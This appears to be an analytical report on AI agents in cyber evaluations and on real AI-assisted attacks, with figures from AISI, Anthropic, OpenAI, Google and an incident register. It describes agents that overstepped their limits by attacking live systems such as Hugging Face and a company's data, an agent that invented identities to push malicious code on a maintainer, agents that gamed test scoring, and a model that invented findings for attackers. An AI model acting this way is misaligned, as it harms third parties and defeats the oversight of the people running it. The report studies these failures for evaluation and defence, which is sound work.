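AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs by seven models on two cyber ranges. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and none of them broke out of the test environment. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

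Mythos 5 overstepped in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of its 35 (3%). These percentages are poor estimates of how often the models would do this from a clean start, because the runs were not independent. A single agent took most of the actions in one sustained effort. It left behind accounts and files, with instructions for using them, and later agents found and reused them.

The agent's most serious action was trying to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused. The agent also sent files to real people, hoping they would run them. One recipient suspected that the code was malicious and opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance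 had prevented it.

This was the first time AISI had seen an agent try to manipulate real people during a test, and the agent did so without being told to. The incident provides little evidence of how well deception would work, because software maintainers are used to checking strangers' code, and staff in an ordinary accounts department might be easier to fool.

### Tasks that agents couldn't finish or leave

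Agents usually left the exercise after failing to make progress in it. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the attack on Hugging Face. Those 198 tasks made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

Many of the 198 tasks are probably impossible, though some may only be very hard. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that 30 to 40% of the targets cannot be exploited through the intended flaw. An impossible task causes little trouble if the agent gives up and scores zero, but OpenAI's research model rarely gave up, and some of its agents ran for days.

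OpenAI also found that agents allowed more reasoning were more likely to join the message board. This is a problem for evaluators because the large budgets that reveal a model's full ability also give a stuck agent more time to look for a way around the task.

In AISI's case, a mistake in some prompts led agents to conclude that the exercise couldn't be solved within its rules. AISI thinks this contributed to the incident but doesn't fully explain it, because agents also overstepped in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. At Anthropic, the early version of Opus 4.6 identified that it had made its task impossible and tried to end the run, but a fault in the test software prevented this. The model tried to end the run seven more times, and between those attempts it broke into the stranger's machine.

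Anthropic replayed the internal research model's run from the point where the model discovered that its target was gone, adding an instruction that the model could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. The model gave up within four turns in every replay, so such an instruction might have prevented the incident.

### Did the models think the targets were real?

In July, Anthropic explained its incidents mainly as an operational failure. The models had been told they were in a simulation, and their written reasoning often described the real systems as part of it. Anthropic considered this belief arguably reasonable. In September it revised the explanation, because further experiments suggested that the models' stated beliefs did not explain their actions well.

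The main experiments used resampling. Researchers cut the record of an incident at a chosen point, changed some of the evidence the model saw, and let the model continue from there many times. They compared its behaviour with replays from the unchanged record. If the model attacked only because it thought the target was simulated, evidence that the target was real should have stopped it.

| Model | Change to the record | What happened in the replays |
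|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the internet was real | The model said the target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but still acted outside the exercise in about 45%, much as before |
| Mythos 5 | A flat statement that the system was on the public internet | It never published the software by its original route, but looked for a simulated alternative in 22% |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company had existed for years | It acted against the company in 67%, compared with 69% before |
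| Opus 4.7 | A notice that access was not permitted | It acted against the company in 23%, mostly by reading data |
| Internal research model | A fictitious company name in place of the real one | It never stopped its attack, compared with 5.5% before |
| Internal research model | A statement in its own reasoning that the company was real | It always stopped |

Recognising that the target might be real made little difference to Mythos 5 until the evidence was impossible to explain away. The model could interpret the evidence correctly. When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each result from the incident on its own, they judged that 79% came from real systems, but during the incident the model had clearly said so for only about 1%.

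Having a plan under way seems to have affected Mythos 5's judgement. When researchers inserted a reminder to attack only the systems named in the task, the model stopped 90% of the time if the reminder came immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time if it had taken three turns since the reminder.

Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and partly to recklessness. It also said it should not have relied only on what the models wrote to make strong claims about what they believed.

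The three models differed, however. When researchers interrupted the replays to ask whether the company was real, Opus 4.7 said it was in 89% of its answers. But in 75% of its answers to another question, it said that it had permission to access the company's systems. This is why a notice about permission changed its behaviour but evidence of the company's age did not.

The most encouraging finding from July was that the internal research model had stopped its attack when it recognised a real company. Anthropic had cautiously suggested that more advanced models might respond better. But when researchers replayed the run from that moment in the experiments, the model stopped within the next ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so its original decision may have been due to chance.

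Resampling is imperfect because each replay starts from a record that already contains harmful actions, which may encourage the model to continue, and because the researchers' edits can't perfectly reproduce a live environment. Anthropic also relied on AI graders to classify most of the results. The company is more confident in differences between conditions than in any single percentage, and the conclusions about Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7 rest mainly on those differences. METR agreed to investigate all four incidents independently.

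These results make it harder to use the incidents as evidence of capability. A model that treats its surroundings as a simulation has as little reason to avoid detection as one on a range without defenders. But a criminal would want an agent to attack even when it is clear that the target is real and off limits. All three models became much less likely to continue when the record made this explicit, so a criminal might have to deceive or retrain them first.

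Anthropic also built simulated versions of the incidents to test newer models. In a capture-the-flag exercise that could not be solved within its rules, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after writing that the environment was fake. That was correct, so the result doesn't show how they would behave against real systems. The automated tester also tried to provoke bad behaviour, so the percentages are probably higher than in an ordinary test.

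### What the scores would have shown

Cheating can make a test score far too high. Within hours of setting up the message board, OpenAI's agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any ExploitGym task without exploiting anything. They could have passed every task, including the impossible ones, by submitting these flags. They didn't because they had read the ExploitGym paper, which describes a second check to confirm that the agent used the intended flaw. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the company's own version of the test lacked this check.

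OpenAI's later ExploitGym results therefore call for some caution. If the company was still scoring only captured flags in November, GPT-6 Cyber's score should be compared with all the flags that Claude Mythos Preview captured, which reduces GPT-6 Cyber's lead from a factor of three to two. OpenAI may have changed its scoring after the incident.

Shared discoveries can also inflate scores. In RAND's study, leftover progress did this on a small scale. At OpenAI and AISI, the agents deliberately left discoveries for each other.

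Cheating also becomes more common if training rewards it. OpenAI found that cheating had increased during the training runs that contributed to the research model. In one case, an agent assigned to recreate a software library gained access to the original and copied it, and training rewarded the result. Anthropic found a similar effect in a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack. None of its production models attacked the simulated company, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained to exploit faulty scoring did so in 38% of runs. The simulation used deliberately easy exploits, so it measured willingness to attack rather than skill.

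But the same scores could also make agents look much less capable than they were. OpenAI says the attack on Hugging Face did not improve the agents' scores. An agent that gave up after five minutes and one that helped take over a production cluster would both get zero if neither submitted a flag. Opus 4.7 never found its flag either, so its run would count as a failure even though it had copied a real company's user data.

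An ExploitGym score could therefore have been 100% even if the agents had exploited nothing, or 0% even if they had broken into a company. Evaluators have to examine what the agents did to tell these cases apart, which is difficult because there are so many long records. Anthropic's first search, which used AI agents, missed the records that contained the fourth incident. At AISI, general security monitoring flagged the unsanctioned activity on 28 July, three days after it began.

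The agents' motives are easy to misread too. Hugging Face inferred that the attackers wanted to steal solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, concluded that the agents were mainly looking for clues about how the scorer worked. Most already had the correct flags. They spent days attacking a company to get around a check that didn't exist.

### How much the circumstances helped

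According to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, AI safety experts saw the Hugging Face attack as a sign that OpenAI's models had reached a "critical" level of cyber capability. The more the agents relied on unusual conditions, the less the incidents support that conclusion.

All three organisations had switched off safeguards that normally block dangerous requests, which matters for predicting what the public versions of the models would do. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, its standard coding software and instructions reduced the rate at which models compromised outside infrastructure by more than 99%. But safeguards don't change what a model can do, and a criminal who runs an open-weight model can remove them.

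Exposed credentials also helped the agents. OpenAI's agents found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset, and one of Anthropic's models used a password it had found in a file. Human attackers look for exposed credentials too, so finding and using them is a real skill. The credentials explain only part of the Hugging Face attack, because they gave the agents ordinary user accounts, and the agents then needed previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's software to reach its internal systems.

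The agents' budgets were much larger than most attackers would need for a single attempt. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and allowed some of them far more reasoning than its customers can buy. It hasn't published the cost. As a rough guide, AISI paid about $85 for a run of 100 million tokens with Claude Opus 4.6. At that price, 700 runs would cost about $60,000 and 20,000 runs about $1.7 million. A well-funded criminal group could afford $60,000, but it might need to spend $1.7 million because nobody knew in advance which agents would make the important discoveries.

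The choice of targets probably inflated the agents' success more than anything else, because no agent had to attack a particular organisation. Anthropic's internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets, tried to get into several and broke into one. Opus 4.7 happened to find a badly protected company with the right name. OpenAI's agents turned to Hugging Face because it might hold something useful, and they also tried other attacks that failed. The incidents are therefore good evidence that agents can break into some real systems, including those of a technology company with its own security staff, but much weaker evidence that an agent could break into an organisation that an attacker had chosen beforehand.

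We also can't calculate a success rate from these incidents. Anthropic found six break-ins among 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, but most of those runs may never have had internet access. At OpenAI, about 700 agents out of at least 20,000 joined the attack, which is 3.5% at most. That share is low mainly because few agents found the message board, since nearly all the agents already on it took part.

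The agents' goals limited the damage in every case. At Hugging Face, the only customer content they read was five datasets that appeared to be connected with ExploitGym and a related test, but they had administrator-level access to several clusters and could have changed or deleted far more. The small amount of harm is no reason to think that the same access would have been harmless if an attacker had wanted to extort money or sabotage the company.

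## Reports and counts of real AI-assisted attacks

Spies and criminals have used AI agents to harm victims they chose, whereas the agents in the 2026 evaluation incidents were trying to pass a test. These attacks are the most direct evidence of what agents achieve in open-ended operations. But outsiders learn of an attack only when a company, government or journalist publishes an account, and these accounts seldom cover failures.

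### The GTG-1002 campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign by GTG-1002, its name for a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group used Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

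The attackers built a scaffold that split each operation into small technical jobs and gave them to several copies of Claude. Each job looked legitimate on its own, and the attackers told Claude they worked for security firms and were running defensive tests. Claude mapped networks, found and exploited weaknesses, tried stolen credentials and sorted the data it had copied. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work independently.

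People chose the targets and approved the move from scouting to attack, the use of stolen credentials to go further into a network, and the final choice of data to steal. These decisions took little time. In one example, Claude spent 1 to 4 hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and the operator spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing its work. In another, Claude spent 2 to 6 hours on a database, and the operator spent 5 to 20 minutes.

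Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them. It reported credentials that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the attackers had to check all its results. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. ARTEMIS had made similar mistakes on the university network.

### What sceptics questioned

Sceptics in the security industry objected that nobody outside Anthropic could check the account. The company named no victims and published none of the technical traces that would let other organisations look for the same attackers. It didn't explain how it had calculated the 80 to 90% figure, beyond mentioning the speed, volume and pattern of Claude's activity. It also has a commercial interest, since it sells AI for cyber defence and the report urges security teams to use AI.

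The objection is strong against the percentage but weaker against the account as a whole, because Anthropic could see what the attackers had asked Claude to do and outside researchers could not. The account also embarrassed the company, because it showed that the attackers had got past its safeguards with a simple cover story.

Other sceptics pointed out that the attackers relied mainly on standard open-source tools and broke into few of their targets. The use of standard tools doesn't conflict with Anthropic's claim that an AI had operated them, since human penetration testers use the same ones. The low number of successes matters more. If "a handful" means four or five, the confirmed success rate was about 15%. But large technology companies and government agencies are probably harder to break into than most organisations, and Anthropic may have missed some successes.

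### Why a share of the work doesn't measure autonomy

An agent's share of the work in an attack depends on how many actions it takes. If people take 20 actions and the agent takes 80, the agent's share is 80%. If the agent then runs 900 more routine scans, its share rises to 98%, although people still make the same decisions. At its peak, Claude carried out several operations per second, so scanning alone could have given it a very high share.

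The operator's share is different when measured by time instead of activity. In Anthropic's first example, it is between 1% and 14% of the combined time, depending on which ends of the two ranges are paired.

An agent's autonomy depends on how well it would do without a person's help. Suppose an operation has three approval points, and the agent's proposal is sound 70% of the time at each. Working alone, the agent gets through all three 34% of the time. If a person catches every bad proposal and sends the agent back until it produces a sound one, the success rate nearly triples, to almost 100%, even though the person does a tiny share of the work.

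The invented credentials suggest that the human checks mattered in this way. But Anthropic doesn't report how often the operators rejected or corrected what Claude proposed, and if they approved everything, their checks added nothing. The campaign therefore doesn't show how many intrusions Claude would have completed alone, though it does show that an agent could carry out most of the steps in a real intrusion in 2025.

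### Anthropic's cases from 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In most of the cyber cases, agents carried out or coordinated the attack, while people set the targets and reviewed the data theft. This time, Anthropic published technical traces for several of the groups.

| Group | What AI did | What people did | Result |
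|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-20006, Russian espionage | Ran phishing campaigns, rebuilt malware, sorted stolen data | Directed intrusions and refined the automated workflows | Took email from at least eight organisations and over 300,000 identity records from a government body |
| GTG-50014, criminals with suspected links to the ShinyHunters group | Explored victims' systems, wrote scripts, copied data | Set general goals and demanded ransoms | Took data from thousands of organisations through their software suppliers |
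| GTG-10007, Chinese-speaking espionage | Searched for unknown flaws around the clock and scouted foreign governments | Built the workflows and joined in some intrusions | Targeted about 50 organisations and took data from an education company and a government agency |
| GTG-50020, Russian-speaking criminals | Tested and attacked many targets in parallel | Defined what to attack at each target | Stole an AI vendor's access keys but never reached the unreleased Claude model it wanted |
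| GTG-50029, one French-speaking hacktivist | Helped to develop an exploit, reviewed code, scouted websites | Chose political targets and assigned the tasks | Broke into at least four websites and took about 140,000 records from a campaign platform |

Anthropic says GTG-1002's methods have since spread to every type of attacker the company investigated. In one intrusion by a ShinyHunters affiliate, agents did nearly all the work over about 34 hours. In another, the attacker went from one stolen token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours.

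The criminals' instructions were often vague. They might tell an agent to use a credential or retrieve data from a broad set of targets, and leave it to examine its surroundings and decide what to do. Anthropic adds that the criminals themselves often didn't understand the systems. This is good evidence that agents can fill in missing details during a real attack, which most tests don't require. It doesn't show how reliably they do so, because Anthropic doesn't say in how many intrusions the agent guessed wrong.

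METR found that agents are weak at stealth, but the Russian group GTG-20006 partly got around this in its work on malware. Its agents had to keep changing the malware until security products no longer detected it, which the agents could measure. Attackers can thus turn part of an open-ended operation into a specified task. They can check for automatic detection before the attack starts, but they can't check this way whether a human analyst will notice something odd.

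Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable and new, and it says they aren't typical misuse. It found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models, which have additional safeguards, so the attackers in these cases used weaker models than the company's best. The cases can't show what an attacker would achieve with a model as capable as those that solved Zero Energy.

### An attack with nobody steering it

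*Google flags urgency as AI reshapes cyber threats* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that, as of April 2026, Google had not yet widely observed fully agentic attacks on a mass scale. In September, Google described criminals who had used a team of agents to run a mass exploitation campaign in six hours, a case covered in ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*. But it still hadn't seen an attack that was autonomous from start to finish, according to eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns Hackers Are Turning AI Agents Into Attack Tools*.

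In November, Google said that Russian-speaking hackers had run the first fully automated AI cyberattack. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes attackers moving from simple prompts to autonomous teams of agents. Its main case is a system Google calls exploit_agent. When a software maker releases a security fix, the system compares the old and new code, infers what the flaw was, then writes an exploit and runs it. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, reports that Google's analysts believe no person was involved at any stage of the intrusion.

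Google found exploit_agent on an exposed server that also held data taken from victims. The operator seems to have been most interested in French websites in media, entertainment and education. The stolen data show that at least some of the attacks worked, but not how many failed.

Someone built the system, connected it to AI models and decided which software it should watch, so "no person" does not describe the whole attack. Kelli Vanderlee, a Google analyst, said more precisely in Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* (2026) that the attackers had automated finding the flaw, writing the exploit and using it to get in. In the same article, Craig Costello of Queensland University of Technology more cautiously described a system set up to attempt break-ins without a person steering each step. The server also held scripts for exploring victims' systems, but they are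 not evidence that an agent decided what was worth stealing.

Existing tests also represent this part of an attack better than any other. An agent can learn from a security fix that a flaw exists and roughly where it is, and ExploitGym gives agents much the same information. Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, reports Google's view that attackers may find it more efficient to work from fixes than to look for unknown flaws, because a fix limits the code they have to study. Rising scores on exploit-writing tests would have been a reasonable warning that this kind of attack was coming.

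Google says agents running without restrictions are noisy, which makes them easier to detect for now. The agents on AgentCyberRange were also noisy. Noise did not stop exploit_agent from stealing data, perhaps because few people were monitoring the websites it attacked.

Google's claim to have found the first such attack applies only to attacks that people carried out deliberately. OpenAI's agents had already broken into Hugging Face in July without being told to.

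### A campaign with a known number of targets

Most reports give the number of victims without the number of attempts. *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026) gives both for one campaign, which Reuters first reported. On 25 September, a hacker launched agents against more than 1,200 websites. The agents worked without further help over the next few weeks and breached about 100 companies, including the farm equipment maker Deere and the engine maker Cummins. IBTimes UK's *'It's Not Script Kiddie Stuff'* (2026) attributes the campaign to a Chinese-speaking hacker who used Cairn, an open-source attack tool.

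The success rate was about 8%. The hacker spent around $5,000 on tokens from DeepSeek and Anthropic models, or about $4 per target and $50 per breach. An agent with this success rate would look weak in a test, but the rate is high enough for an attacker who doesn't care which companies they breach, as in the earlier calculation for many targets.

The 8% is still hard to compare with a test score. The hacker may have picked websites that already looked vulnerable, which would make the figure too high for companies in general, and breaching a website may give an attacker very little.

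In another campaign, attackers got into the administration panels of 429 websites but stole records from only four organisations, according to The Hacker News' *CyberXero Uses Claude Code in Campaign That Stole Over 628,000 Ukrainian Records* (2026). This could be counted as 429 successes, four successes or one successful campaign, depending on how success is defined.

Speed also varies widely between victims. In late August, attackers began exploiting two flaws in PaperCut, which is print management software. A later campaign, which researchers at GreyNoise believe relied on AI-written exploits, hit hundreds of organisations. Riley reports that in one of these intrusions, the attackers gained administrator control of the victim's network within minutes. This single case doesn't show how fast a typical intrusion was, or whether most intrusions went beyond the print server.

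### The Swiss cases

The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) reports that Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre has confirmed five attacks by AI agents, four of which succeeded. Three of the five targeted operators of critical infrastructure, a category that includes electricity and water suppliers. Two of those three succeeded, without causing major disruption. The Centre has not named the victims, and the attackers are unknown.

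A success rate of 80% would be about ten times that of the campaign against 1,200 websites. Selective reporting could easily produce this difference, because the Swiss figures include organisations that came forward voluntarily. Suppose agents attacked 1,000 organisations and broke into 50. If 8% of those 50 reported the break-in and 0.1% of the other 950 reported the attempt, the agency would hear of four successes and about one failure. The reported success rate would be about 80%, even though the true rate was 5%.

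With so few cases, a single report can also change the success rate a lot. In its first notice, the agency said that the agents had got in every time. Two days later, it gave the figure of four in five. The agency didn't explain the change, but one newly reported failure would be enough to cause it.

The cases show that agents can break into real critical infrastructure operators, but they don't show that the agents reached any equipment. The Swiss agency also says that agents switch methods when defences respond, a form of recovery that many tests barely measure.

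Italy's computer security response team also reported that it had directly observed agents breaking into many systems within a few hours. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. *Autonomous AI agent hit Spanish firm with vulnerability scans* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes an agent that scanned a company in Spain for weaknesses before reaching its files.

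The British agency says the attackers are using familiar weaknesses, such as exposed credentials and missing authentication, but faster and more cheaply than before. For organisations with these weaknesses, a high score on a range without defenders may not greatly overestimate what an AI agent could do in a real attack.

### Attacks that failed

Perplexity, an AI company, has published a rare account of a failed attack. According to The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026), an agent spent two weeks in October and November looking for credentials to cloud services and AI models. It used more than 40 disposable accounts and at one point sent about 48,000 requests in 13 minutes. It never reached Perplexity's internal services, private customer data or secrets.

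The agent was good at getting past small obstacles. It opened a new account whenever it hit a request limit, and it tried another technique when one failed. But several of these techniques were variations on one idea, and a single well-designed check stopped them all.

Perplexity's monitoring first flagged the activity on 2 November, between five and nine days after the attacker created the first accounts. Even a company with good defences could therefore miss an attack this noisy for several days. Most organisations that block an attack don't report it, but Perplexity had a reason to publicise its success.

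Investigators found an exposed server with files from related attacks, in which the attackers had obtained cloud credentials at two other companies. The agent would seem ineffective from the Perplexity case alone, but with these attacks included, it appears to have succeeded against two of three known targets. Neither is a reliable success rate, because the attackers may have tried many other targets.

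Some attacks partly succeed. Forlini reports that an autonomous agent attacked the coding platform OpenCode for 48 hours in October. It broke into some users' accounts and spent their money, in some cases as much as $1,700.

Clear evidence of attackers giving up on well-defended targets is harder to find. The attack on Perplexity ended, but it is unclear whether the attacker gave up or Perplexity shut the agent out. GTG-50020 tried more than a dozen ways to reach the unreleased Claude model, and all of them failed. It also attacked about 30 AI companies in four days with nearly the same method each time, which suggests it was looking for an easy way in rather than concentrating on one difficult target.

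GTG-10007 may be another example. The group used automated workflows to target organisations around the world, but its members worked hands-on only against victims in China. Foreign governments may have been too hard to break into, or the group may have had other reasons.

Attackers who pay $4 per target have no reason to persist with a difficult one. The agents in the September campaign failed against about 1,100 websites, which hardly mattered to the hacker. Good defences can protect a particular organisation from such a campaign without greatly reducing the total number of victims. The failed attempts to reach Anthropic's unreleased model are more like the work of a spy who needs one organisation's secrets.

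### A register of 289 attacks

*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) is an online register of attacks in which the attackers used, or probably used, AI. It listed 289 attacks between January 2023 and 17 November 2026. The AI ran the attack on its own in 25 of them, was semi-autonomous in 67, and assisted a person in the other 197.

Daniel Miessler, who writes a newsletter about security and technology, built the register in the autumn of 2026. In *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using*, Miessler (2026) says that he wanted to find out how much attackers really use AI, and that the register has certainly missed some attacks and got others wrong. The register relies on published reports, so it can't be better than they are.

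The register grades the evidence for each attack.

| Grade | Evidence that the attacker used AI | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | The AI provider, the victim, a government or the main investigator says so and has evidence such as usage records | 146 |
| Strong | A credible security firm or agency infers it from traces such as AI-written code | 110 |
| Suspected | The claim is plausible, but the evidence is thin or second-hand, or comes from the attacker | 33 |

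These grades concern whether the attacker used AI, not how much the AI did alone. A case can therefore be "confirmed" even if it is debatable whether the attack was autonomous. For example, Anthropic's records of GTG-1002 are good evidence that the attackers used Claude, but they leave doubt about how autonomously it acted.

Only 57 of the 289 attacks (20%) were reported by two or more independent publishers. Another 201 were reported by one, and the register's only source for the other 31 is an incident database. News coverage often adds no independent evidence, because journalists repeat what a company has told them. OECD's *Chinese State-Sponsored Hackers Use Anthropic's Claude AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2025), an entry in a different register, classifies GTG-1002 using press articles, one of which repeats Anthropic's figure of 80 to 90%.

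The register lists each operation once, so a campaign against 1,200 websites counts the same as one faked phone call. Many of the early entries are frauds in which criminals used AI to imitate someone's voice or face. These frauds have little to do with whether an agent can break into a network.

The number of attacks in which AI did some of the attacking has risen sharply.

| Year | Attacks listed | AI ran all or part of the attack |
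|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 0 |
| 2024 | 27 | 0 |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 (16%) |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 (45%) |

Part of this rise must be real, because government agencies and AI companies have independently described the same change. But the share can also rise because autonomous attacks are more newsworthy. If autonomous attacks were 20% of the cases security firms knew about, and firms published them three times as often as other cases, they would make up 43% of published cases. The register is therefore better evidence that the share has risen than of the true share in any year.

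Counts of attack tools are an even less direct measure of successful attacks. Miessler's second register lists 154 open-source tools for AI-driven hacking, of which 14 have appeared in real attacks and seven in confirmed breaches. The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) describes one tool in active use.

The software platform GitHub removed another tool, ARTEX, but it kept spreading. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reports that researchers found 8,427 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet, 90% of which first appeared after the removal. The researchers identified panels by internet address, so an operator who changed address could be counted several times. A panel may also belong to someone who is only experimenting.

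### What the reports leave out

Many of the best-documented attackers were careless. Google found exploit_agent on an exposed server, and the files from the attacks related to the Perplexity case were on another. Unit 42, the security company Palo Alto Networks' research team, learned how one autonomous attack worked because the attacking agent accidentally exposed its files. Attackers who avoid such mistakes are less likely to appear in reports, so the published cases may make AI-driven attacks look clumsier and easier to detect than they are.

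Some victims never notice an attack, as happened with the break-ins during Anthropic's evaluations. AI companies can search their records for misuse, but those records cover only their own models. Exploit_agent could use models running on the attacker's own computers, where no provider can monitor them.

The reports also often omit which model the attackers used. The register names a model for 119 of its 289 attacks, or 41%. Comparing an attack with a model's test scores requires knowing the model, as well as the scaffold, the budget, the safeguards and any human help. Outsiders may also be unable to tell whether a model refused a task or failed for technical reasons.

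Published attacks are better evidence that something is possible than of how often it works. One well-documented success disproves a claim that agents can't do something. The absence of a certain kind of attack is much weaker evidence that they can't, since attackers may not have tried it, may have lacked access to the best models, or may have succeeded without anyone noticing.

### The share of flaws that attackers exploit

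Counts of exploited software flaws avoid one of these problems, because nobody has to decide whether the attacker used AI. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026), citing the security firm VulnCheck, reports that the number of flaws recorded in 2026 had passed 100,000 by mid-November, more than twice the total for 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share of recorded flaws that attackers exploited stayed near 1.4%.

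If the share of flaws that attackers exploit stays steady while the total grows, the number exploited still rises. At 1.4%, 100,000 flaws include about 1,400 exploited ones, compared with fewer than 700 in a year with under 50,000 flaws. Google's counts of zero-days, flaws that attackers exploit before the software's maker knows about them, also rose. Otto reports that Google counted 22 exploited zero-days in August, compared with 11 per month earlier in 2026 and an average of eight per month in 2025. August may have been an unusual month, but the increase is large.

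The 1.4% also doesn't measure the number of victims. One flaw in a widely used program can expose hundreds of organisations, as happened in the PaperCut campaign, and an attacker with a stolen password may not need a flaw at all. The share for 2026 counts only detected exploitation, and it may still rise because attackers have had little time to exploit the flaws recorded in the autumn.

Even so, the figure helps check predictions based on test scores. GPT-6 Cyber solved nearly half of ExploitGym, while attackers are known to have exploited only about one in 70 recorded flaws. Something other than the ability to write exploits therefore probably limits how many flaws attackers use. Most flaws may give attackers too little access, or affect software that few worthwhile targets run.

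AI can also increase the supply of exploits without making many of them usable. People published hundreds of supposed exploits for two flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, within days of the fixes on 21 October. Most didn't work, and Google thinks AI probably wrote them.
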